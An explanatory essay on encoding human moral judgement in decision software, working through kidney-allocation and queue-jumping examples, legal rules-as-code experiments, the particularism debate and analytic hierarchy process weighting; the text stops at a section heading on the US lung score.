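# Encoding human moral judgement in algorithmic decision systems: rules, learned models and audits

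## What it means to encode a moral judgement

A decision system is software that decides something about a person or a case, or that supplies part of what an official uses to decide it. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the test is whether the software assists or replaces human judgement, discretion or critical thought. Software using any technology can qualify, from a short list of fixed rules to a neural network, even if it only produces a score for an officer to look at.

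A program that turns away applicants under 18, because a regulation sets that age, replaces nobody's judgement under the Canadian test. The people who wrote the regulation have already done the judging. A program that ranks applicants by criteria that staff drew up from their own experience does replace judgement, even if it is just as simple. Part of that judgement may be technical, such as whether a transplanted organ will last. Part of it may be moral: what is fair to the person who has waited longest, or how much it should matter that someone has a family to look after. An encoding is any formal stand-in for people's moral judgement inside a decision system, whether it consists of rules, numbers or a trained model. Researchers have tried to build encodings for kidney transplants, food donation deliveries and self-driving cars, among other things, according to Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues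 (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*

### Why anyone wants moral judgement in software

Speed is one reason to leave a moral decision to a computer, since there is no time to consult anyone when a self-driving car is about to crash. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, add that some decisions, such as which advertisement to show, are too small to bother a person with, though millions of them together may matter a good deal. They also point to moral choices that involve computation beyond human ability, such as those in kidney exchange, the subject of their paper. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another. Finding the best set of trades in a large pool is a very hard mathematical problem, so several countries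 use algorithms for it.

A kidney exchange might have three patient-donor pairs. In one, the patient has blood type A and the donor type B. In the other two, the patient has type B and the donor type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so two patients get kidneys and one goes without. An algorithm that only maximises transplants has no basis for choosing between the two type B patients, and as Freedman and colleagues note, the outcome then depends on details of the solver. This is a better argument for encoding moral judgement than speed or scale, because one of the two patients will get a kidney even if nobody decides which one should. The exchange can break the tie by a criterion such as age, or it can leave the choice to the solver, which would be hard to defend to the patient who loses.

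People who favour encoding also hope for consistency. A program with fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same case, and a human committee may not. But if one number in the program is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time that number matters, whereas a tired committee's mistakes are scattered. Public opinion seems mixed too. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation, and 13 thought AI could be useful there, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

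### Two patients and one kidney

A real pair from an experiment makes the rest easier to follow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people recruited online two fictional patients at a time and asked which of them should receive the only available kidney. In the second of their two studies, participants saw 60 pairs in each session and could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. Most pairs were random combinations of features, but six came back twice in every session, and the researchers designed three of those six to divide opinion. This is one of the three:

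| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Hours of work a week expected to be possible afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Obesity level | normal weight | overweight |

In the table's pair, patient A received 63.2% of the choices and patient B 36.8%. These are shares of choices, not people, because each participant saw the pair many times and some did not always pick the same patient. Waiting time and capacity for work both favour B, and A's advantage in years of life is modest. Another repeated pair was an easy case. One patient stood to gain 20 years of life and the other 5, and the first also had more dependents, a longer wait and a normal weight. Only working hours favoured the second patient, and the first received 99.2% of the choices.

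A verdict is the answer a person or a system gives on one case, such as "Patient A should get the kidney". Each row of the table is a feature, a property of the case on which the verdict may depend. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts towards the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient gets 1 point for each year of life gained, 2 for each dependent, 1 for each year of waiting and 0.1 for each weekly hour of work, and that obesity adds nothing. Patient A then scores 25 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 35, patient B scores 20 + 2 + 7 + 3 = 32, and A gets the kidney. If each year of waiting is instead worth 3 points, A scores 45, B scores 46, and B gets the kidney. The patients are the same in both calculations, so whoever chose the weight for waiting time decided the case, perhaps without having considered one like it.

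An explicit rule is a condition and a consequence that people write and can read. For example, a rule might give the kidney to the patient who would gain at least ten more years of life than the other, and otherwise to the one who has waited longer. In the easy pair, this rule picks the same patient as nearly everyone. In the pair from the table, the difference is only five years, so the rule uses waiting time and picks B, against the majority of choices.

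To build a learned model, a computer adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs match, as closely as possible, a set of verdicts that people have already given, so nobody has to write down the rule or the numbers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted such a model to each participant, and its parameters were weights like those added up above. Weights can also come from a committee, as they do in many working kidney exchanges. A neural network usually has far more parameters, and there may be no single one that represents waiting time.

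All of this assumes that the table's five rows include every morally relevant fact about the patients. That was true in the experiment, because the patients were fictional. In a hospital, someone might find out that B's two extra years of waiting came from a lost file, or that A's dependents have other relatives next door. A case is open-ended when nobody can list its morally relevant features in advance. Six of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed expressed uncertainty about their judgements, even noting that more information about the patients might change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the idea that moral cases are open-ended to Aristotle, who thought that ethics was ultimately about particular cases and that no theory could cover them completely. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call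 the computational version the feature problem. Before applying any moral norm, a system has to pick out which aspects of a situation matter, and there is no general method for doing so. They point out that tests of moral reasoning have the same limitation, because a test covers only the features its designers thought of.

### What people judge and what is right

Describing who is likely to get a job is different from prescribing who should get it. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, note that philosophers often trace this distinction to David Hume, and they give a hiring example in which it matters. Two candidates for an interview have identical qualifications and differ only in race. A forecaster who knows the record of discrimination may well predict that the employer will pick the White candidate, but that prediction is no reason to pick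 the White candidate.

The figure of 63.2% is descriptive. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, so each participant was prescribing, but the tally of their answers describes what 52 people chose. Kierans and colleagues define the descriptive task as predicting P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give to a question q. For the pair in the table, that distribution is 0.632 for A and 0.368 for B. They define the normative task as taking q and a moral theory T, and producing a judgement j with a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of T. Success at one task does not ensure success at the other. A program could reproduce the 63-to-37 split without containing any reason to prefer either patient. Another program could validly derive "patient B" from the principle that the patient who has waited longest comes first, yet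 its answer would differ from most of the answers people gave.

Even a perfect copy of people's verdicts could be wrong, and there are concrete reasons to worry when those verdicts come from past practice. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models on past offers to predict which kidneys would be hard to place, so that officials could consider offering those outside the normal waiting-list order. Their most accurate model made correct predictions for 81.5% of the kidneys in the test set. They still saw reasons not to simply copy past decisions. Old records show what people did rather than what they should have done, past allocation shows socioeconomic disparities, and a decision that was sensible ten years ago may be a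 poor one given newer research.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that survey answers, like records, do not establish what ought to happen, even though a researcher can ask about it directly. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim or conformity, or may have misunderstood the question, and the paper argues that no amount of further data about choices removes this ambiguity. That is too strong in one respect, because asking the same person the same question many times, as Boerstler and colleagues did, helps to tell a whim from a settled view. But repetition cannot show whether a settled view is mistaken.

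One reply is to assume a moral framework, for instance that the kidney should go to whomever most well-informed citizens would choose, and to use the data only to fill in the numbers. *The Specification Trap* counters that this merely moves the gap elsewhere. It does, but it also puts the moral assumption in writing, where people can read and challenge it. There is also a reason to consult people even if they may be wrong: Keswani and colleagues cite the view that those affected by a system have a moral claim to be heard in its design. Hearing them does not guarantee a correct answer, so a hospital that consults people for this reason still needs some way of noticing when they have got something badly wrong.

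### Writing principles down or learning from examples

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, divided early over where the morality should come from. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described a top-down approach, in which programmers encode an ethical theory, and bottom-up strategies, in which a machine acquires moral behaviour through learning. They argued that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some would require a computer to trace the endless consequences of every act. They also observed that learning the way children do is not very reliable at producing moral human beings. They discussed a moral version of the Turing test, which a machine would pass if a judge could not tell descriptions of its actions from descriptions of a person's, but warned that matching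 humans might be too low a standard.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes both approaches. The program JEREMY, named for the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, applied the written principle that one should choose the action with the greatest net pleasure. The user rated the pleasure each affected person would feel from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the program multiplied the two ratings for each person and added up the results. An action very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to displease another very much (0.5 × −2) scored −0.2. The program did this arithmetic strictly and impartially, which people often fail to do. But the principle can permit killing one person to save five, and Anderson and colleagues abandoned it for reasons of this kind.

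Their second program, MEDETHEX, learned from examples. It dealt with a patient who refuses a recommended treatment, where the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers described each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. This allowed 18 possible cases. The program used four of these, with ethicists' verdicts attached, to derive a principle that covered the rest. The principle was a logical rule that people could inspect, so written and learned morality were already not entirely separate. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the program could learn only as far as the experts agreed, and people do not agree about the pair of kidney patients.

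Other early programs also worked from examples. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists Truth-Teller (1995) and Sirocco (2003), which reasoned from stored cases, and a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained to classify acts of killing and allowing to die. Most early work in the field was nonetheless top-down, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024). This review found a steady rise since 2020 in systems that learn by trial and reward, mostly with no particular moral theory behind them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, Freedman (2017) had already set aside the top-down method and estimated people's values from their answers to a survey.

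*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model that learned moral verdicts from a large body of examples. The paper compares the split in machine ethics to the older one between rule-based AI and machine learning, and argues that scientists are in no position to decide which moral principles a machine should follow. It argues that learning from people at large would avoid this problem, provided the examples were numerous and carefully chosen. However, someone still has to choose the examples and decide whose verdicts to include.

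Neither approach settles what to do about patients A and B. Can rules, weights or a trained model capture what people judge in such a case, when people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves? How could anyone check the result, when it can only be compared with more human judgements? And does encoding change the judgement, so that the software applies a standard that none of the respondents held?

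## Writing the judgement as explicit rules

The most direct way to encode a moral judgement is to write it down as a rule. Anyone can check the rule against a case, and an official can tell the person who loses exactly which condition they failed to meet. But people usually apply a rule with exceptions they have never had to put into words, and software will miss those exceptions unless someone writes them into it.

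### A rule for a queue

A sandwich queue is a simpler example than kidney allocation, which mixes moral judgement with a lot of medicine. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the familiar norm against cutting in line. In one of their settings, five people are waiting to order sandwiches at a deli with a single cashier, and someone wants to go straight to the front. The reason varies between cases. For example, one customer has dropped his spoon, and another is diabetic and urgently needs sugar.

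To write a rule for this deli, someone has to list the facts that the rule may use, state the main condition and its consequence, add exceptions, and decide which exception wins when two of them apply. Suppose the facts are whether the person is buying something, whether they have an urgent medical need, and whether the request will take more than a minute. The main condition is that anyone who arrives later waits. With exceptions, the rule might look like this, and the cashier stops at the first line that fits:

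1. If the person has an urgent medical need, serve them now.
2. If the request will take more than a minute, they wait.
3. If they are not buying anything, serve them now.
4. Otherwise, they wait.

The table applies this invented rule to six requests from the study. The verdicts come from the rule, not from the participants.

| Request | Line that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 1 | served now |
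| A customer has a series of questions about a catering order for next week | 2 | waits |
| A technician has a series of questions about the oven he has come to repair | 2 | waits |
| A customer eating soup has dropped his spoon | 3 | served now |
| A customer eating lunch wants more tap water | 3 | served now |
| A customer eating lunch wants to buy another soda | 4 | waits |

The order matters as much as the wording. If the one-minute limit came first, a diabetic customer whose purchase took two minutes would have to wait. If the exception for people who are not buying came before the one-minute limit, the catering customer could hold up five people with questions about next week. Logicians call such a rule defeasible, meaning it holds unless an exception overrides it. An author who cannot rank the exceptions could instead give each one points and add them up.

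Under the one-minute limit, the oven technician has to go to the back of the queue, even though everyone in it may be better off if the oven works. A fifth line could let through anyone whose request benefits the whole queue. But that might also include a customer who has noticed that the bathroom is out of toilet paper, another case from the study, so somebody would have to decide how large the benefit must be.

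### How people judged the queue-jumpers

Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to the deli (12 requests), a queue for a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). Participants answered yes or no to whether the person could skip the line. They also rated, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), how this would affect the first, middle and last person waiting, the whole line, and the person skipping it. Finally, they answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

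Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees from one request to the next. If everybody followed the rule "never cut", it would have been close to zero for every request, and under "cutting is fine unless you want the main service", it would have been close to either zero or 100%. Verdicts correlated most strongly with ratings of what would happen if everyone cut, which suggests that people consider whether they could grant the same permission to all. The benefit to the person cutting made no clear difference. Verdicts at the airport differed significantly from those at the deli and the bathroom.

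Graded approval does not, however, show that any single person judges without rules. If 60% of participants approve of a request, each participant might be applying a strict rule, with different people using different rules. Awad and colleagues note that people may disagree about whether a deli's main service is selling food or providing anything that comes from the cashier. The averages therefore rule out only one simple rule that everyone shares.

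In a later summary under the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could predict individual verdicts. Their best model is close to a long list of if-then rules. For each combination of location, reason for skipping and ratings of the consequences, which it sorts into four bands, it gives the verdict that was most common in the training data. It predicted 78.7% of verdicts correctly. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, also scored 78.7%, so the more readable model was no less accurate. But its rules were derived from people's answers, and none of the six models was a rule written by hand.

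People may also decide on exceptions through reasoning that no list contains. Levine and colleagues (2024) describe a "virtual bargain", in which someone imagines how the people affected would negotiate, and allows breaking the rule if they would reach an agreement. A cashier can do this for a request that nobody has made before. Only the last line of a list of exceptions would apply to such a request, which is one reason some researchers prompt a language model about exceptions instead.

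### Open texture

Adding lines does not help when the meaning of a word in an existing line is unclear. The diabetic customer has an urgent medical need. It is unclear whether another customer in the study, who is extremely hungry because he has just fasted for 24 hours for a colonoscopy, has one too. He fasted for a medical reason and his hunger is real, but he is probably not in danger.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that better drafting could not remove the penumbra, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not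 decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart's, doubted that a rule applies clearly even in its core cases. He imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet whether the rule forbids it seems to depend on the rule's purpose. This is a more serious problem for software than the roller skates, because a programmer who knows that a word is vague can have doubtful cases sent to a person, but nothing about the truck would mark it as doubtful.

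A rule's author can try to remove the vagueness by replacing "urgent medical need" with a measurement, such as a blood sugar level below some threshold. Staff at the counter then don't have to interpret anything. But a customer who is having an allergic reaction no longer qualifies, while one who feels fine but is slightly below the threshold does. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) similarly argues that ambiguity lets people fit the law to individual cases, whereas code is more specific and less flexible than the provision it implements, so developers end up building in their own interpretation.

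### Programmers and lawyers who coded the law

Programmers can encode even a simple law in very different ways. A speed limit ought to be among the easiest laws to automate, because it involves comparing a sensor reading with a fixed number, and the driver's intent does not matter. Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed data from a car's hour-long commute and had each work alone on a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the experiment.

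The text of the law left more to interpretation than it seemed to. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, but a sensor takes them continuously, so a program must decide whether a minute of speeding is one offence or dozens. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control at the limit, and a program with no tolerance would fine that driver too. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers had to choose between the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, and its intent, which would let minor ones go. When the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could add a back door for herself.

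That answer is striking because the programmers were objecting to their own work. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, offer an explanation: lawmakers wrote such laws implicitly assuming that enforcers would show leniency and discretion. Police catch only some speeding drivers and usually overlook a few miles per hour over the limit. Even red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The rule drivers face in practice therefore includes officers' judgement, so a program that encodes only the written limit is stricter than the system it replaces.

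The programmers had no legal training, but legal training does not remove the problem. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-week experiment in which legally trained people encoded parts of Australian federal legislation. Whether the coders had agreed on key terms beforehand affected the results. Early attempts treated coding a law as close to literal translation, an approach that researchers now question, according to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024).

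Coders who agree on terms can still write different rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports on three experienced coders who worked on the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. After they settled on a common vocabulary, 85% of their terms matched in meaning, but their rules were only 26% to 53% similar when compared by meaning, and 10% to 30% similar when full correspondence was required. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, found that combining manual and automated checks on the code could make the rules significantly more alike.

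However, three coders can agree and all be wrong. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* points out that only the courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and only for provisions that somebody has litigated. A team that encodes what people think is fair in kidney allocation has no comparable authority to check its interpretation against.

Different readings of an electoral law can also change who wins. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of the Italian electoral law using data from the 2022 general election, describes how implementers who interpret the same text separately can reach different outcomes. It also cites a more optimistic view from researchers who turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program and found that doing so exposed hidden imprecision, which people can then address.

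This benefit depends on someone noticing. Catala is a programming language designed so that lawyers can read a statute and its code side by side. Its developers taught a group of French lawyers to read it in a two-hour session, and seven then said they could certify that a piece of code did exactly what the law required. The developers had planted a bug in the code, and two of the seven spotted it. *Catala* (2021) calls this very encouraging after so little training, which is fair as a judgement of how well the lawyers learned the language. They were also unfamiliar with the American tax law in question. But five of them were willing to certify faulty code that they could read, so making a rule readable does not ensure that anyone has checked it.

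### Judging the facts and judging the violation

Suppose a rule is short, everyone agrees on its wording, and nobody disputes how its parts fit together. It might still fail to reproduce people's verdicts, because someone has to establish the facts that go into it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes. Each code listed three features, and any one of them was enough for a violation:

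- **Clothing** (an office or school dress code): high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt.
- **Meals** (a school food policy): high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- **Pets** (an apartment building's rules for dogs): large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance.
- **Comments** (guidelines for an online forum): negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language.

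For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. In the descriptive condition, 20 people who had not seen the code looked at each item and answered yes or no to whether each of the three features was present. The researchers then applied the if-then rule themselves, counting one "yes" from a participant as a violation. In the normative condition, 20 other people read the code, judged directly whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. In total, 3,373 people took part.

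Deriving violations from factual answers produced more of them than asking people to judge violations directly, though in principle the two methods should give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. In an invented example, 11 of 20 people say the dog in a photograph is large, and nothing else about it breaks the code, so the derived violation rate is 55%. Another 20 people are asked whether the dog breaks the code, and 8 say it does, so the direct rate is 40%. A system that follows the majority would ban the dog under the first method but allow it under the second.

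The share of items with a significant difference between conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement about the facts, it reached 63% for meals. People are also most likely to appeal decisions about contentious items. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap between conditions would probably be smaller in an ordinary canteen.

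Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition to test whether people in the descriptive condition had lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means something different in an office than on a beach. It asked the same factual questions but added a sentence about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. The results still differed significantly from the direct judgements for up to half of the contentious items. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items that differed from the direct judgements, from about 4% to about 10%.

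The difference also appeared in the features themselves. For 11 of the 12, people were less likely to report the feature when they were also judging a violation. Wrongly calling a dog large is harmless if the question is only about dogs, but under the pet code somebody could lose their home or pet. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the stakes, so it could not test the explanation directly. Asking about compliance rather than violation made no significant difference, nor did having people give their reasons before rather than after the verdict.

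Balagopalan and colleagues tested models trained on each set of answers against direct human judgements. The models trained on factual answers were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on direct judgements improved it by about 5.5%. The results for comments were noisy, however.

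The derived verdicts are no use for encoding how people judge, because the people who read the dress code and applied it reached different verdicts. A school could still reasonably defend the derived verdicts by arguing that it wants its code enforced as written and that lenient judges are mistaken.

Moral psychology gives another reason to doubt that a system can establish the facts first and judge them second. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) writes out a theory in which an act seems more wrong as the agent's intention, the victim's vulnerability and the harm connecting them increase. If the victim cannot suffer, wrongness is zero, which is how the theory explains why people do not condemn damage to a rock. In the theory, the inputs are not independent of the verdict, which makes the formula hard to use as an explicit rule even though everyone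 applies the same one and differs only in the inputs. For example, when a company's boss cares only about profit and a policy happens to harm the environment, people tend to call the harm intentional. If the policy happens to help, they tend to call the help unintentional, even though the boss's attitude is the same. A system that asks people whether an act was intentional may therefore be recording moral verdicts as facts. The paper does not test its mathematics against people's judgements.

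### Whether morality can be codified at all

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that better drafting could not prevent all such failures. He thought that however carefully someone writes down their moral outlook, applying the code mechanically will sometimes strike that same person as wrong, even though they haven't changed their mind. On this view, a kind person is sensitive to what a situation requires, and that sensitivity cannot be reduced to a formula that someone without it could apply. McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Even someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and no further instruction can replace that sense.

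Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. This view is called holism about reasons. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but if you stole it from a library, I may have no reason to give it back to you at all. The queue study has a similar example. Wanting the main service counts against a customer who would like another soda, but someone who is about to vomit should be let through because they want the toilet more than anyone else in the line.

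Holism is awkward for a designer who expects each fact to always count the same way. But Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have pointed out that it does not by itself show that rules are impossible. "Return what you borrowed, unless the lender stole it" is a rule in which the same fact matters in one case and not in another. Rules would be impossible only if the list of "unless" clauses had no end, and holism does not establish that. McDowell does argue for this, but he relies on the expectation that new cases will keep turning up, which is easier to believe about kindness than about a deli.

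Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to views of this kind in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). They argued that people learn words such as "right" and "fair" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that other speakers can understand and often predict. If right acts had nothing in common at the level of ordinary description, no set of examples could teach anyone to do this, so there must be a pattern. A particularist can answer that only someone who already shares the moral outlook can see the pattern, but then has to explain how beginners come to share it.

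If the reply succeeds, it shows that a pattern exists and that people can learn it, but not that anyone can write it down. People also learn to recognise faces from examples, yet hardly anyone could state a rule for recognising their own sister. The argument therefore gives a designer grounds to try a learned model. It supports an explicit rule only where the pattern is also short and depends on facts that the software can obtain.

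The argument gives only limited support even to learned models. A child learns what is unfair by seeing the whole situation, including faces, history and other people's protests, but a model of kidney allocation might get only five facts about each patient. If the pattern depends on something outside those facts, such as a lost file, fitting the model to more verdicts will not help. The argument also doesn't guarantee that everybody has learned the same pattern, and the near-even splits on some pairs of kidney patients suggest that they have not.

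### Rules derived from ethicists' verdicts

A program can derive an explicit rule from people's verdicts, so nobody has to think of the rule first. Anderson and colleagues' program MEDETHEX derived one from ethicists' verdicts. It says that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would either cause some harm or sacrifice a great deal of good.

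Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson extended the method to other subjects with GenEth (2014). An ethicist describes a case with two possible actions, identifies the duties involved, scores how strongly each action satisfies or violates each duty, and states which action is better. The program takes the difference between the two scores for each duty, then searches for a set of minimum differences that covers every case where the ethicist preferred the action and none where the ethicist did not. The resulting principle has the form "prefer this action if it is better on one duty by at least a given amount and worse on another by no more than a given amount", usually with several such alternatives. When a new case contradicts the principle, the program revises it. If no revision works, either the verdicts are inconsistent or the description lacks a duty that matters, and the ethicist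 has to find out which.

The Andersons tested principles from four areas, including medication reminders and assisted driving, by putting 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The ethicists' answers agreed with the program's 88% of the time. That is a good result for rules that people can read, but one of the five ethicists worked on the project, and about 60% of the questions came from cases on which the program had trained. Another difficulty is that someone has to assign the scores, deciding for example that a missed dose violates the duty to avoid harm by one point and not two. After the experiments with clothes and dogs, there is little reason to assume that such scoring is a neutral report of fact. The principle is explicit, but people still make part of the judgement when they choose the scores.

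### Telling whether a rule is enough

Some decisions need only a rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that a program for calculating French income tax passed all 476 usable tests that lawyers at the tax administration had written for 2018. Tax has advantages that moral judgement often lacks. Most of the facts are already numbers, somebody has the authority to settle what the words mean, and there are worked answers to test against. A minimum age for donors or a closing date for grant applications has the same advantages, so using a learned model for either would only add a new source of error.

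For anything less clear-cut, a simple check is to have two people independently apply the draft to the same fifty cases, including some that neither they nor the author have seen before. If their verdicts match, the wording is clear enough. Where they differ, each has filled a gap with their own judgement, and the author can decide what the rule should have been for those cases. It also helps to ask a separate group for direct verdicts on the same cases, without any intermediate questions about facts. If the rule's verdicts are consistently harsher than theirs, it probably lacks an allowance that people make without mentioning it.

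A program can do well in tests and still contain a choice that nobody noticed making. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* notes that researchers working on the French housing benefit found small interpretive choices through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing the program's outputs with a reference. To find such choices in a kidney rule, an author has to go through it line by line with people who know the cases and ask what they would do if a patient's file had been lost.

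The pattern of exceptions also helps show whether a rule can be completed. If the first hundred cases produce six exceptions and the next hundred produce none, the rule may be close to complete for cases of that kind. If every batch brings as many new exceptions as the last, or if a fact that helped people in one batch has to count against them in the next, adding more lines is unlikely to complete the rule. Rule writers in this position tend to add a clause such as "unless there is a good reason". A clerk can apply that clause, but a program cannot until someone specifies what counts as a good reason.

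## Setting points and weights by asking stakeholders

Adding up points, instead of ranking exceptions, suits decisions like the one between the two kidney patients, where several things count and none is decisive. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and the US transplant network based its national score for lungs partly on what patients, surgeons and others said should matter most. It published much of its working, so anyone can trace which parts of the score came from their answers.

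### What a weighted score assumes

A weighted score adds up each rating r times its weight w, as in the sums for the two kidney patients:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a hospital rates lung patients from 0 to 100 on urgency, expected benefit from a transplant, and closeness to the donor, with weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. A very urgent patient with ratings of 80, 40 and 20 scores 63.6. A less urgent patient with ratings of 50, 90 and 90 scores 64.0 and gets the lungs.

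The less urgent patient wins because a larger benefit and a shorter journey make up for lower urgency. Every weighted score allows such trade-offs. Some people think no saving in travel could justify letting the sicker patient die, and a weight cannot quite express that view. They can only make the weight for distance so small that it does little more than break ties.

Adding up scores also assumes that each feature counts the same whatever the others are. Ten more points of urgency add 6.5 to the total whether the transplant would give the patient twenty years or one, though someone might reasonably think that urgency matters less when surgery would hardly help. A designer can handle this by adding a feature for the combination, or by excluding some patients before scoring. The lung network's software excludes nearly all candidates whose blood type is incompatible with the donor's, because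 no number of points could make up for that.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Few people could say offhand that distance should have a weight of 0.12, so the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from easier questions. Respondents compare pairs of features and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Other methods infer weights from choices between patients, as Bradley-Terry models do, or use predicted survival instead of asking stakeholders, as the UK's liver score does.

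Suppose a respondent says that urgency counts 3 times as much as benefit and 5 times as much as distance, and that benefit counts 2 times as much as distance. Each answer fills two cells of a table, because if urgency counts 3 times as much as benefit, benefit must count a third as much as urgency.

| | Urgency | Benefit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Benefit | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
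| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Column total | 1.53 | 4.50 | 8.00 |

The weights come from dividing each cell by its column total and averaging along the rows. For urgency this gives 0.652, 0.667 and 0.625, which average 0.65. Benefit comes to 0.23 and distance to 0.12. Saaty's own version uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights here to two decimal places.

The three answers do not quite fit together. If urgency counts 3 times as much as benefit, and benefit 2 times as much as distance, then urgency should count 6 times as much as distance, but the respondent said 5. The consistency check measures how serious this is:

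1. Multiply each row of the table by the weights and add up. For urgency, 1 × 0.648 + 3 × 0.230 + 5 × 0.122 = 1.948.
2. Divide by that row's own weight, which gives about 3.01. The three rows average 3.004. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of features.
3. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, one less than the number of features. The result, about 0.002, is the consistency index.
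4. Divide by 0.58, the average index for tables of this size filled in at random. The ratio is about 0.003.

Saaty suggested that respondents reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.1, so this respondent passes easily. If they had called urgency and distance equally important but kept their other two answers, the ratio would be about 0.32 and they would fail.

Weights that pass the check can still be too imprecise to decide close cases. If the respondent changes the 5 to a 6, the answers become perfectly consistent and the weights become 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The very urgent patient now scores 64.4 and the other 63.3, so the lungs go to the very urgent patient instead. Both sets of answers pass, and few respondents could explain why they chose 5 over 6.

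### How the US lung score got its weights

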